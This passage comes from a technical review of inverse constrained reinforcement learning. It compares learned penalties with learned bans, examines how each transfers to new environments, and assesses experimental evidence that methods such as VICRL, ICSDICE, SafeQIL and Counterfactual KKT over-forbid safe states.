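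On the grid, the penalty remained after the reason for it was gone, and the agent lost reward. The accident in room A was the opposite failure, because the penalty was too small for the new task and the robot did something dangerous. In both cases, the learner had combined the expert's goals and constraints, and then one changed without the other.

### When the learner knows neither

If both the reward and the constraint are unknown, the two ambiguities combine. In the example with two actions, all of these explain a 75–25 split:

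- a reward gap of 1.10 and no limit
- a gap of 2 and a limit of 75%
- a gap of 50 and a limit of 75%

More recordings of the same task won't distinguish these explanations. Raising the reward of the second action by 1 would separate the first explanation from the others, since an expert with no limit would then choose that action 89% of the time. Someone would have to relax the limit to distinguish a gap of 2 from a gap of 50. A learner that only watches can't make either change.

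One might hope that experts with different tastes would provide this variation naturally. If a driver who likes fast roads and a driver who likes scenery both stay off the same road, a shared ban is a better explanation than a coincidence of taste. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, build a method on this idea. It takes unlabelled trips from several types of expert and repeats three steps:

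1. Estimate how likely it is that each trip came from each type.
2. Update each type's preferences, which are weights on features such as grass and rocks.
3. Forbid unvisited states one at a time, as long as each new ban raises the average log-likelihood per trip by more than a threshold.

The main test is a grid with grass, rocks, water and plain ground. One expert likes grass and the other likes rocks, and neither can enter water. Given ten trips by each expert, the method forbade the water tiles and recovered each expert's main preference. It also forbade several harmless tiles that neither expert had visited.

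Shah and colleagues call a state forbidden only if banning it raises the likelihood for all types at once. Because of the usual maximum-entropy bias, any unvisited state that the experts could reach passes this test, so only the threshold limits the bans. They warn that if the threshold is too low, the method will treat a tile that the experts merely disliked as forbidden.

The results for water illustrate the ambiguity. The method forbade water and also gave it a negative weight for both experts, and either would explain why they avoided it. An expert who strongly dislikes water would rarely enter it anyway, so a ban improves the fit only a little. Once the method has banned every water tile, neither the real trips nor the predicted ones contain any water, so the data no longer change water's weight. The final weight probably depends on how early in training the method imposed the ban. Testing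 whether the experts dislike water would require demonstrations in which they are allowed to enter it.

Shah and colleagues also compared their method with two earlier ones on a 5-by-5 grid. The mean squared error of the recovered constraints was 0.027 for theirs, against 0.25 and 0.36. But in a separate test with 50 random seeds, their method had an error of 0.0267 with a single type of expert and 0.0233 with two, a small gain compared with a standard deviation of more than 0.03 for either version. If the two tests are comparable, most of the improvement over earlier methods doesn't come from separating the experts' tastes. The two-type version did explain the trips slightly better, as Shah and colleagues claim. Their method requires the number of types to be set in advance, and it handles only hard constraints.

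### The case for learning a penalty

Most constraint learning methods assume a known reward, which avoids the ambiguity of inferring both the reward and the constraints. This leaves open whether they need to solve a constrained problem.

The usual training loop has three nested parts: the policy, the multiplier λ and the cost function. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) argues that the multiplier is unnecessary. The multiplier and the cost function affect the policy only through their product, so the learner can learn the product directly. For example, a cost of 1 on room A with a multiplier of 2.5 has the same effect as a cost of 2.5 with a multiplier of 1.

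Their Theorem 4.1 states when this works. The set of candidate cost functions must be a convex cone, so that any multiple of a candidate is also a candidate. The problem with three parts then has the same value as the simpler one with two:

$$\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi}\ \bigl[J_{r-c}(\pi_E)-J_{r-c}(\pi)\bigr].$$

This is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, except that part of the reward function is given. Later papers call the learned term −*c* a reward correction.

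The networks in many earlier methods don't satisfy the condition, because their costs lie between 0 and 1. A cost of at most 1 can't keep an agent out of room A unless a multiplier enlarges it. Hugessen and colleagues let the cost grow and propose several changes to keep training stable. One version clips the learned cost to a positive range and rescales the task reward to a standard size. Another lets the cost fall slightly below zero and adds a penalty for any cost on state-action pairs from the expert's trips. They also use separate networks to estimate future reward and future cost, because the reward is fixed while the cost keeps changing during training. They reset the last layer of the policy network from time to time, because a policy trained at first with almost no constraint may be hard to change later.

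They report that the simpler method matches or outperforms earlier ones on a collection of simulated control tasks, and is easier to implement and tune. It also lets constraint learners use existing techniques for inferring rewards from a fixed dataset. A post about the work, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, adds that inferring a constraint under a known reward should be easier than inferring a whole reward, but the three-part loop may be harder to solve than the problem it was meant to simplify.

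This is a good argument against the loop, but the theorem covers only one reward in one environment. With several tasks, the multiplier may have to differ between them, as it does in Kim and colleagues' method, and one cost function can't account for several multipliers. With soft rules, there may be no single penalty that suits every task, as Lindner and colleagues showed. Hugessen and colleagues also concede that a convex cone breaks an assumption behind Kim and colleagues' convergence guarantees, but they reply that large neural networks often fall outside those guarantees already.

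### Fewer samples but a weaker guarantee

In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) accept that reward correction is easier to learn and ask what happens when the learned correction is transferred to a new environment.

To compare the amount of data each approach needs, they imagine a learner that can query any state and action. Each query returns a sampled next state and a sample of what the expert would do. The learner estimates the set of all reward corrections that explain the expert, or the set of all cost functions that do. Up to logarithmic factors, the numbers of samples sufficient for an accuracy of ε are

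$$\frac{4\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{for corrections},\qquad \frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2\,|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{for costs}.$$

The second bound is larger by a factor of order 1/(1−γ)², which is about 11 when γ is 0.7, 100 when it is 0.9 and 10,000 when it is 0.99. The learner needs the extra samples to estimate the reward advantage, which it uses to decide which actions should have a cost. The quantity σ also grows when some action's reward advantage is close to zero, because it is then hard to tell whether the action earns more reward than the expert's.

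These upper bounds apply to one sampling method, so they don't prove that learning a cost function requires more data. The method also relies on queries that a learner with only a fixed set of recordings can't make. Still, the direction of the result agrees with the faster training Yue and colleagues saw in their experiments.

Their Lemma 5.2 shows the advantage of a hard constraint. If an action would earn more than the expert's choice in both the old and new environments, and the true constraint forbids it in both, then every cost function in the feasible cost set gives it a positive cost. A hard constraint allows no cost, so an agent that obeys it will avoid the action in the new environment too, whatever the rewards there.

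In the four rooms, A is such a case. It is the shortest route on both tasks, so a learned ban on it keeps working when the other routes get longer. But the lemma covers only dangerous routes that were better than the expert's route on the original task. C was not, so the lemma provides no protection if someone locks B and C turns out to be dangerous. It also doesn't guarantee that the agent can still do its job, since, as Yue and colleagues point out, blocking everything the expert didn't do would be a trivial way to stay safe.

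Theorem 5.3 describes when a reward correction fails. Under the corrected reward, the expert's action beats the forbidden one by some margin in the old environment. In the new environment, the agent takes the forbidden action if its value rises relative to the expert's by more than this margin and it also beats every other alternative. For example, with the penalty of 2.5, the expert's action B beats the forbidden action A by 0.5. On the new task, the value of B falls by 3 and the value of A stays the same, so A beats B by 2.5.

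Yue and colleagues give a slightly richer example on a grid of two columns and five rows. The goal is worth 10, γ is 0.7, and a forbidden cell lies on the shortest path. At the cell before it, the agent can go up through the forbidden cell or turn right and take the long way round. With a correction of −3 on the forbidden cell, the values are

$$Q(\text{up})=-3+0.7\times 7=1.9,\qquad Q(\text{right})=0.7\times 3.43\approx 2.40 .$$

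The agent turns right, as it should. In the new environment, the goal is worth 20 and movement is less reliable on some of the cells. The same correction gives

$$Q(\text{up})=-3+0.7\times 14=6.8,\qquad Q(\text{right})=0.7\times 5.78\approx 4.05,$$

and the agent goes straight through the forbidden cell. A correction just beyond −2.5 was enough at first, but the new environment needs one beyond −5.75.

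### Soft limits and new dynamics

A soft constraint gives less protection because it allows the agent to incur some cost. Yue and colleagues therefore claim only that a learned cost function works no worse when the reward changes, not that it stays safe under a soft constraint. They tested this on a grid with a threshold of 0.015 by raising the reward at the goal from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The reward correction was safe up to 1.4 and unsafe from 1.6, while the learned cost function was safe at every value tested.

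A learned cost function can also fail when the dynamics change. Suppose that one visit to a cell truly costs 1 and the threshold is 0.8, ignoring a discount that affects every number equally. The learner might learn a cost of 0.85, which is also above 0.8 and so explains why the expert avoids the cell. Now suppose the action that leads there works only 90% of the time. The true expected cost is 0.9, still above the threshold, but the learned expected cost is 0.765, so the agent treats the route as allowed. The demonstrations determined the learned cost only well enough for the old dynamics, just as they determined the penalty on A only well enough for the old route lengths.

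Theorem 5.7 asks a different question, which is how much reward the agent gives up by using a learned cost function in the new environment. It assumes that the true constraint stays the same and that the agent has an entropy bonus. The loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{\eta}\,\max\Bigl\{\tfrac12\,d_1^{2}\sin^{2}\theta_{\max},\ \frac{2\varepsilon_1}{\sigma_R}\Bigr\}.$$

Here *d*₁ is the remaining error in the cost function, and θ measures how much the dynamics have changed. The undetectable cost changes, which are the potential shapings from earlier, depend on the dynamics, and θ is the largest angle between the set for the old dynamics and the set for the new. When θ is large, an error that made no difference under the old dynamics can matter under the new ones.

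The other term, ε₁, is the loss that the learned cost function would cause with the new reward but the old dynamics. The theorem takes ε₁ as given, so it leaves open the question about rooms C and D, where a new reward alone is enough to expose a false ban. It also assumes that every policy spends at least some minimum time in every permitted state. This can hold if trips may start anywhere, but it fails in the four rooms, where an agent that always takes B never enters C or D.

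The constants make the bound hard to use in practice. On a grid like those in the paper's experiments, with 49 cells, eight moves and γ = 0.7, the formula for σ_R has a factor of about 3.2 million in its denominator. Even a small ε₁ could give a bound too large to be informative. The theorem is more useful for showing which changes matter than for certifying a particular robot.

### What the transfer experiments tested

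Yue and colleagues compared learned cost functions with reward corrections on four 7-by-7 grids, using three random seeds. In the original environments, a random move replaced the agent's choice 5% of the time and reaching the goal was worth 1. In the new ones, random moves were twice as common and the goal was worth 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the four grids. The reward corrections converged faster in the original environments but led to unsafe policies in the new ones. The learned cost functions took longer to converge, but their policies became safe and approached the expert's reward.

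This confirms the theory, but the test puts penalties at a disadvantage. The goal is the only source of reward on these grids, so the new reward is the old one multiplied by 2, 7 or 15. An agent that rescaled rewards to a standard size before adding the correction would see no change in reward. Hugessen and colleagues already rescale rewards in one of their versions. Part of the failure may therefore come from mismatched units. Rescaling wouldn't help in the four rooms, though, because the new task changes the length of B relative to A.

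A second experiment used a simulated two-legged runner that must not go too far backwards. The new environment raised the reward by only 10% and added noise to the robot's observations. As before, the reward correction reached zero violations sooner than the cost function in the original environment but failed to keep the robot safe in the new one, while the cost function transferred better. Because the reward and the noise changed together, the experiment can't show which caused the failure.

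A learner could also train a penalty and later use it as a constraint. If it has put a penalty of 2.5 on A and nothing on the other rooms, it can treat those numbers as costs on a new task and adjust a multiplier until the agent incurs none. On the task with lengths 2, 7, 8 and 9, any multiplier above 2 keeps the agent out of A. This would keep the simpler training and lose only the fixed size of the penalty. Yue and colleagues compare a fixed correction with a constraint that the agent solves afresh, so their experiments do not test this combination. The combination works only if the learned penalty is zero on the safe routes, since otherwise the agent may have no route without a cost.

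A learned penalty can also work better than a learned ban. Suppose the learner wrongly objects to C and D, and someone locks B. With hard bans on A, C and D, the agent has no route. With a penalty of 10 on A and 3 each on C and D, the routes through A, C and D total −12, −8 and −9, so the agent correctly goes through C. A large enough reward can override a penalty, which is helpful when the prohibition is false but dangerous when it is true. The choice between a ban and a penalty therefore depends partly on how many of the learned prohibitions one expects to be mistakes.

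### Whether the constraint belongs to the world or to the vehicle

Constraints seem to transfer well because they describe the world, and a wall is in the same place for everyone. Anwar and colleagues made an early claim of this kind, reporting that their learned constraints carried over to agents with different bodies. Qadri and colleagues' result about the driver and the tree challenges the assumption behind this claim, because the learned constraint also covers the states from which a crash is inevitable. Control theorists call the states where failure has already happened the failure set, and they call the larger set the backward reachable tube.

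Suppose a vehicle is driving straight at a wall and can only brake. At speed *v* and with maximum deceleration *a*, it needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. If it is any closer than that, it will hit the wall.

| Speed | Heavy vehicle, brakes at 2 m/s² | Light vehicle, brakes at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 4 m | 1 m |
| 8 m/s | 16 m | 4 m |
| 12 m/s | 36 m | 9 m |

Both vehicles have the same failure set, which is every position inside the wall, but at 8 m/s the tube starts 16 metres from the wall for the heavy vehicle and 4 metres for the light one.

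Demonstrations can't separate the tube from the failure set because, as Lemma 4.1 states formally, a policy avoids the wall exactly when it avoids the tube. (If there are disturbances such as wind, the tube contains every state from which the worst possible disturbance would cause a crash, so the argument needs an expert who guards against the worst.)

Theorem 4.2 then shows that an idealised learner picks the tube. Its first policy has no constraint and a bonus for entropy, so it spends some time in every state it can reach, including the tube. The expert has the same bonus and spends some time everywhere except in the tube. The learner trains a classifier to distinguish the policy's states from the expert's. The best possible classifier scores each state by how many times as often the policy visits it as the expert does. The score is infinite in the tube, where the expert never goes, and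 finite everywhere else. Forbidding the states with infinite scores therefore forbids exactly the tube after one round.

Moving this constraint to another vehicle can go wrong in either direction. If the light vehicle learns the constraint from the heavy one, it will avoid being 10 metres from the wall at 8 m/s, although it could stop in 4 metres, and will lose only time. If the heavy vehicle learns the constraint from the light one, it will treat the same state as safe and crash. Yue and colleagues' Lemma 5.2 covers neither case, because it applies only to actions that break the rule in both environments.

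A penalty on the same states has the same problem, because the problem depends on which states the learner marks as bad, not on whether enough reward can justify entering them. Anwar and colleagues' result is compatible with this, since for robots that can stop almost at once, a tube is barely larger than the failure set.

The tube and an over-conservative solution both forbid more than the expert's own rule, but they differ in whether the expert could ever have shown the extra states to be safe. Room C is safe, and one trip through it would prove that. The heavy vehicle can never safely pass within 16 metres of the wall at 8 m/s, so no number of demonstrations would remove the ban on that state. The heavy vehicle loses nothing by obeying that ban, while a false ban on C reduces the agent's reward as soon as someone locks B.

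A real learner can make both mistakes. In Theorem 4.2, the learned set is exactly the tube only because the entropy bonus makes the expert visit every safe state. If the expert always takes the single best route, the classifier also gives infinite scores to safe states off that route, so the learned set contains the tube and every other state the expert didn't visit. More varied demonstrations would remove some of those safe states from the learned set, but the tube would remain.

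The learner needs other information to recover the wall from the tube. One option is to make the constraint depend on position but not speed. Then, if the heavy vehicle has ever crept up to the wall, every position in front of the wall must be allowed, and only the wall itself remains forbidden. Another option is to watch several vehicles and forbid only the states they all avoid. In the example, this reduces the boundary at 8 m/s to 4 metres. A heavy vehicle must still combine the wall's location with its own braking distance to work out its own tube, because neither result lists the states that are safe for it.

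## Second dispute: whether over-forbidding shows up in experiments

A false ban on C doesn't lower the agent's reward until someone locks B, so an experiment that only repeats the demonstrated task can't detect it. Researchers typically train an agent under the learned constraint, then record how much reward it earns and how often it breaks the true constraint. In the four rooms, an agent that has learned {A} and one that has learned {A, C, D} get the same scores.

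### Measures that can detect a false ban

To tell these agents apart, we have to look beyond the expert's route. We can count the safe rooms the learner forbids, measure the agent's reward on tasks nobody demonstrated, or count the new tasks for which the agent has no permitted route. The table gives all three measures for three new tasks: one with B locked, one with B and C locked, and one with B and D locked.

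| Learned rule | Original task | Safe rooms forbidden | Reward with only B locked | New tasks with no route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | −4, no violation | 0 of 3 | −5 | 0 of 3 |
| {A, C} | −4, no violation | 1 of 3 | −6 | 1 of 3 |
| {A, D} | −4, no violation | 1 of 3 | −5 | 1 of 3 |
| {A, C, D} | −4, no violation | 2 of 3 | no route | 3 of 3 |

Counting the safe rooms that a learner forbids is the most direct measure, but it requires knowing the true constraint and choosing which states to count. On a floor plan, we can count every square. A robot with 27 state variables has too many states for that, so researchers count over a sample of recorded states, and the result depends on where the sample came from.

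Reward on new tasks is easier to measure, but it can drop for other reasons, such as poor training. A mistake also doesn't always change the reward, since {A} and {A, D} earn the same reward when someone locks only B.

Comparing how much the learner forbids in total with how much it should forbid can miss mistakes, because they can cancel. A learner that wrongly forbids C and wrongly allows A forbids one room out of four, the same number as the true rule.

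### The first shared benchmark

Early researchers mostly tested constraint learners in environments they had adapted themselves. In 2022, Liu and colleagues released a shared benchmark with five simulated robots and two highway driving tasks. They trained each expert with knowledge of the true constraint and discarded any run that broke it. The highway experts are also trained programs, but the cars around them follow recordings of real traffic.

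The benchmark compares four learners:

- GACL subtracts a penalty from the reward, which grows without limit as a state's score approaches zero.
- BC2L trains a classifier to tell the expert's trips from the agent's, without using the maximum-entropy model.
- MECL is the maximum-entropy method, in the form that Anwar and colleagues gave it.
- VICRL, which Liu and colleagues introduced, learns a distribution over constraints.

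Each entry below gives the average reward collected before any violation, then the share of trips with a violation, over 100 runs.

| Task | True constraint | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | position ≥ −3 | 3,480; 0% | 870; 47% | 3,020; 40% | 3,810; 0% |
| Ant | position ≥ −3 | 7,210; 0% | 12,000; 0% | 8,550; 0% | 13,700; 2% |
| Pendulum | position ≥ −0.015 | 0.85; 100% | 5.73; 58% | 1.02; 73% | 6.64; 39% |
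| Walker | position ≥ −3 | 28; 0% | 49; 0% | 127; 19% | 93; 7% |
| Swimmer | position ≤ 0.5 | 578; 42% | 141; 84% | 64; 88% | 191; 59% |
| Highway, speed | ≤ 40 m/s | −19.3; 14% | −0.29; 33% | 0.97; 31% | −0.90; 24% |
| Highway, distance | ≥ 20 m | −17.0; 19% | 3.84; 33% | 2.15; 41% | 4.60; 31% |

VICRL did best overall, but no method won on every task.

These scores can reveal through violations that a constraint is too loose, but they show that it is too tight only when it blocks something the agent needs on the same task. GACL's ant never broke the constraint but got about half the reward of VICRL's, so GACL may have forbidden too much, or it may have trained a worse policy. Liu and colleagues attribute GACL's poor highway rewards to the way it adds penalties directly to the reward, which doesn't settle whether the penalties fell on safe states.

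The position limits make a false ban especially hard to detect. The half-cheetah runs more easily backwards than forwards, so Liu and colleagues put the limit behind it. A learner might put the limit at −1 instead of −3, but an agent that starts near 0 and runs forwards reaches neither, so both constraints get the same score.

Liu and colleagues sometimes treat stricter constraints as an improvement. They write that if no expert visited certain places, it is reasonable to infer that those places are unsafe. In the four rooms, that inference would rule out C and D. They also found that a moderate amount of noise in the robots' movements reduced violations for MECL and BC2L, which they attribute to stricter constraints. We can't tell from the violation rate whether those constraints were closer to the true ones.

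The benchmark's clearest evidence of over-forbidding comes from its small grid worlds, where one can draw the recovered constraint and compare it with the true one.

Later experiments looked further from the demonstrated route. Kim and colleagues showed the walls their networks learned in the ten-task maze, and Lindner and colleagues tested agents on new goals. Neural-network methods now also depend less on risky exploration, which changes where they get their evidence about behaviour the expert didn't show.

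### Learning from a fixed dataset

*Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) introduces ICSDICE, a method for settings where collecting new data is dangerous or expensive. It learns from two fixed datasets, one of safe expert behaviour and one from weaker policies that may have broken the constraint. ICSDICE estimates which patterns of behaviour would earn more reward than the expert's and looks among them for what must be forbidden. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists it among the methods for demonstrations that cover only part of an environment.

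ICSDICE also encourages sparsity, again favouring constraints that forbid few things, so that what it learns will transfer. It can check some of its bans against recorded behaviour outside the expert's trips. Quan and colleagues report that it recovers constraints accurately and outperforms other methods.

A later test by Zhang and colleagues shows the direction of ICSDICE's errors in a very simple case. The learner had to find the value of a lower limit on the robot's position, given that such a limit existed. They compared a version of ICSDICE with their own solver, which uses the KKT conditions and a model of the robot learned from a single expert trajectory.

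| Robot | True limit | KKT solver | ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | −3 | −2.98 | −1.23 |
| Ant | −3 | −2.05 | −3.99 |

On the half-cheetah, ICSDICE wrongly forbade the stretch from −3 to −1.23, but on the ant it allowed the unsafe stretch from −3.99 to −3. The KKT solver was almost exact on the half-cheetah but forbade nearly one unit of safe positions on the ant, where the demonstrations fit the KKT conditions less well. The KKT solver estimated an obstacle's radius as 0.22 instead of 0.20 for a simulated swimmer and got the radius exactly right for a quadcopter.

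Because only one number is unknown, it is easy to see whether the learner forbade too much or too little. But the developers of a competing method ran this test, using a simplified version of ICSDICE on two robots, so it is weak evidence of how often the full method forbids too much.

### Trading caution against reward

Papadopoulos and Vouros don't try to recover a constraint at all. Their method, SafeQIL, is the one that penalises unfamiliar states and limits the Q-values, or estimated future rewards, of actions there. Write φ(*s*) for its classifier's estimate of the probability that the experts visited state *s*. The agent's reward at each step is in effect

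$$R=\varphi(s)\,r(s,a)+\bigl(1-\varphi(s)\bigr)\log\varphi(s).$$

If the task gives 1 point for a step, the agent gets 0.89 when φ is 0.9, 0.15 when it is 0.5, and −1.97 when it is 0.1.

The agent can still pass through an unfamiliar state if the reward beyond it is large enough. SafeQIL could therefore be less restrictive than a ban on such states, and the question is whether it is in practice.

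Papadopoulos and Vouros tested it on four simulated navigation and object-handling tasks. A person demonstrated each task 40 times with a keyboard, so this is one of the few tests without synthetic experts. Each table entry gives the reward and then the safety cost, with the learners' results averaged over three random seeds. The unconstrained agent uses the same underlying learning algorithm as SafeQIL.

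| Task | Person | Unconstrained agent | SafeQIL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among obstacles | 11.4; 0 | 27.5; 49 | 5.3; 34 | 21.9; 63 |
| Circle within a boundary | 24.3; 0 | 58.8; 392 | 27.1; 29 | 26.3; 5 |
| Press buttons | 14.1; 0 | 19.5; 299 | −3.8; 70 | −14.1; 35 |
| Push an object | 7.5; 0 | 1.5; 245 | −0.6; 57 | −9.1; 56 |

Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that VICRL tends to constrain the policy so much that it fails on the harder tasks. Its low rewards on the last two tasks fit that explanation but don't prove it. On the pushing task, even the agent with no constraint earned far less than the person, so pushing is hard to learn for reasons unrelated to caution. Over-forbidding also can't be VICRL's problem on all four tasks, because it had a higher cost than the unconstrained agent on the first and earned slightly more than the person, at a low cost, on the circling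 task.

SafeQIL always had a lower cost than the unconstrained agent, but on three tasks it got much less reward than the person while still breaking the rules. The person's results show that safer, higher-reward behaviour was possible. SafeQIL may have penalised safe states the person didn't visit, but it may also have learned poor estimates of future reward. Removing the limit on Q-values in the first task lowered the average cost from 34 to 29 but made it vary much more between seeds. With only three seeds, this is weak evidence about whether the limit makes the agent more cautious.

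SafeQIL has no explicit list of forbidden states to check. One could still count the truly safe states that its classifier scores low, but the comparisons between methods use only reward and cost.

### Better trajectories generated from safe data

Zhang and colleagues return to an explicit constraint. Their method, Counterfactual KKT, trains a network *c* that is positive for forbidden state-action pairs and zero or negative for allowed ones.

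The network trains on two kinds of loss, one for the expert's transitions and one for violations that the learned dynamics model generates. The loss on the expert's transitions, averaged over the dataset, is

$$\|\nabla L\|^2+10\,\max(c,0)^2+0.01\,(\lambda c)^2+0.1\,|c| .$$

- The first term comes from the KKT conditions. It is small when the constraint and the robot's dynamics together balance the pull of the reward. *L* combines the reward, the constraint and the error of the learned model for a single transition.
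- The second term penalises the network for forbidding something the expert did.
- The third term encourages the multiplier λ to be small away from the boundary. λ is tied to *c* by a formula that makes it 50 on the boundary and close to zero well inside the allowed region.
- The last term is the activity regulariser. It stops the network from giving every expert transition a large negative value.

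The activity regulariser encourages the learner to forbid more, unlike the penalties on forbidding that other learners use. It pulls the constraint's values for the expert's states towards zero, the boundary between allowed and forbidden, so a state that differs only a little from them can fall on the forbidden side. When Zhang and colleagues removed it from a simpler version of the method, the learned constraint allowed more behaviour on all five robot tasks.

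The other loss uses the generated violations:

1. Take 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and add random noise to the controls.
2. Run the original and noisy controls through the learned model from the same starting state.
3. Add up the reward along each trajectory, plus an estimate of the reward still to come after the last step.
4. If the noisy trajectory earns more, train the network to raise the average value of *c* along it above a positive margin.

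This is Chou and colleagues' argument from better trajectories, with a learned model in place of known dynamics. Lemma 1 proves that a better trajectory must break the rule in at least one step if the expert is globally optimal and both the model and the estimate of later reward are exact. But the training raises the average cost over all 24 steps. In the example with rooms F and G, this would raise the cost of both rooms even if only G were dangerous.

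### How a model error becomes a false ban

Suppose a learned model of the four rooms predicts a length of 3.5 for the route through C, which is really 5. The route through C then seems shorter than the expert's route through B, so the learner treats it as a violation. Running the expert's controls through the same model helps because it cancels errors that shorten both routes equally, but it doesn't cancel errors that affect only unfamiliar actions.

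The method gives the model many unfamiliar actions. In the robot tasks, controls range from −1 to 1, while the noise has a standard deviation of 2. If the expert's control is 0, about 62% of the noisy controls end up at −1 or 1. Each trajectory starts from a state the expert visited, but the model may then have to predict movements unlike any in its data, and its errors can build up over 24 steps. The estimate of later reward has a similar weakness because it also comes only from the expert's trips.

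Even a perfect model would produce false violations if a safe trajectory better than the expert's existed, and the expert's training doesn't rule that out. Liu and colleagues found that, in some of the easier tasks in the 2022 benchmark, constraint learners could outperform an agent trained with the true constraint.

Zhang and colleagues checked the generated trajectories against the true constraints, which the learner never saw. The last column gives the share of unsafe states in the data from weaker policies, for comparison.

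| Task and true limit | Selected trajectories with a violation | Unsafe states in those trajectories | Unsafe states in the weaker policies' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 100% | 85% | 23% |
| Ant, joint speeds | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 92% | 75% | 55% |
| Half-cheetah, position | 95% | 87% | 49% |
| Walker, forward speed | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Completely false violations were rare, at 8% of trajectories for the hopper and 5% for the half-cheetah. Safe states within a selected trajectory were more common. They made up a quarter of the hopper's states, and training raised their cost along with the rest. The half-cheetah's trajectories were always safe after one step and usually unsafe by the last, so training raised the cost of the early steps because of the later ones.

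The walker's 97% is less impressive given that 74% of the weaker policies' states were unsafe. The ant's speed limit is a better test because only 23% of the weaker policies' states were unsafe in that task. The method still reached 85% there.

These checks apply the true constraint to the states the model predicted. They show that most of the labels on those states were right, but they don't show that a real robot following the same controls would have reached those states.

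### How much the learned constraint forbids

Zhang and colleagues' overlap scores for the four mazes can't show that a constraint forbids too much, because the scores fix the amount forbidden in advance.

Their planning test comes closer. They planned routes from 20 safe starting points in each maze and counted how many reached the goal. In the maze called Wide, routes planned with the learned constraint reached the goal from 17.7 starts on average, compared with 19 using the true map. In Zigzag, the figures were 18.7 and 20. Some failures came from steering, since agents using the true map didn't always reach the goal either. In all four mazes, the average reward was slightly higher than with the true map, so there is no sign of long detours around false walls. The agents still spent some time in unsafe areas, so they probably shortened their routes by cutting through them.

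The best evidence comes from an ablation study on the five robot tasks. Zhang and colleagues compared the share of the weaker policies' transitions that the learned constraint allowed with the share that was truly safe. They also reported the AUC (0.5 for random guessing), which is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen unsafe state a higher cost than a randomly chosen safe one.

| Task | Truly safe | Allowed | Safe transitions wrongly forbidden | AUC |
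|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 77.4% | 68.1% | at least 12% | 0.83 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 63.2% | 52.8% | at least 16% | 0.62 |
| Hopper | 45.3% | 24.1% | at least 47% | 0.60 |
| Half-cheetah | 51.2% | 36.0% | at least 30% | 0.99 |
| Walker | 25.9% | 20.3% | at least 22% | 0.71 |

The lower bounds in the fourth column follow from the two columns before it. For the hopper, 45.3% of transitions were safe, but the constraint allowed only 24.1%. Even if every allowed transition was safe, the constraint wrongly forbade 21.2% of all transitions, which is 47% of the safe ones. If it also allowed some unsafe transitions, it must have forbidden even more safe ones. A constraint that allowed the same share of transitions at random would have forbidden 76% of the safe ones.

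So the method forbade too much on all five tasks, at least in this sample of behaviour. For the half-cheetah, the network ranked safe and unsafe states almost perfectly, so the error was mostly a misplaced cut-off. For the hopper and the ant with joint limits, the network barely separated them, so moving the cut-off wouldn't help much.

A version trained only on the generated violations forbade every transition in the sample on all five tasks. Policy training leaves out forbidden transitions, so a constraint that forbids them all leaves the agent nothing to learn from. On the half-cheetah and walker tasks, this version's agents had no violations but earned −3 and −6, while the full method earned 2,338 and 410. Someone comparing only violations would have preferred the version that forbade everything. But forbidding everything didn't guarantee safety. The ant with joint limits broke its constraint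 on 163 of 1,000 steps, compared with 15 for the full method.

Adding the KKT-based term made the constraint much less restrictive. For the ant with a speed limit, a version with all the other losses allowed only 1.4% of transitions, and adding the term raised this to 68.1%. One likely reason is that the term penalises a cost that rises steeply just beyond the expert's states, where the multiplier is large.

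The study also shows why the total amount forbidden can mislead. A version that learned only which states the expert had visited allowed 47.1% of the hopper's transitions, close to the true 45.3%. But its AUC was 0.51, close to chance, so it probably forbade about half of the safe transitions and allowed about half of the unsafe ones.

The full method learned the constraint from safe data alone and committed 35% to 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE on the five tasks. It earned more reward than ICSDICE on two tasks and less on three. The lower rewards could come from the false bans, but an agent that breaks a speed limit less often will also earn less when the task rewards speed.

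### What these studies can support

The studies differ in how directly they test for false bans.

| Study | Evidence about false bans |
|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' grid worlds | Direct, from the recovered constraints |
| Kim and colleagues' maze | Direct, from the printed walls and blocked goals |
| Zhang and colleagues' robot tasks | Direct lower bounds, from the share of transitions allowed |
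| ICSDICE with one unknown limit | Direct, but for only two robots and a simplified method |
| Papadopoulos and Vouros' four tasks | Indirect, from lost reward |
| Liu and colleagues' robot and highway scores | Only where a false ban lowers reward on the demonstrated task |

The direct evidence shows that over-forbidding happens in practice, even with a recent neural method that its developers designed partly to avoid it, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. The studies cover a handful of tasks, mostly with synthetic experts, and their true constraints are simple limits on position, speed or angle, or shapes one could draw on a map. It is much harder to check a learner against the rules that human drivers follow when they adjust their distance to the weather and the traffic.

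Experiments with human demonstrations can still measure over-forbidding directly, though. In Papadopoulos and Vouros's tasks, a person gave the demonstrations and the simulator recorded the true safety cost of each step. Researchers could use the same simulator to label a large sample of states the person never visited as safe or unsafe, then count how many of the safe ones each method forbids.
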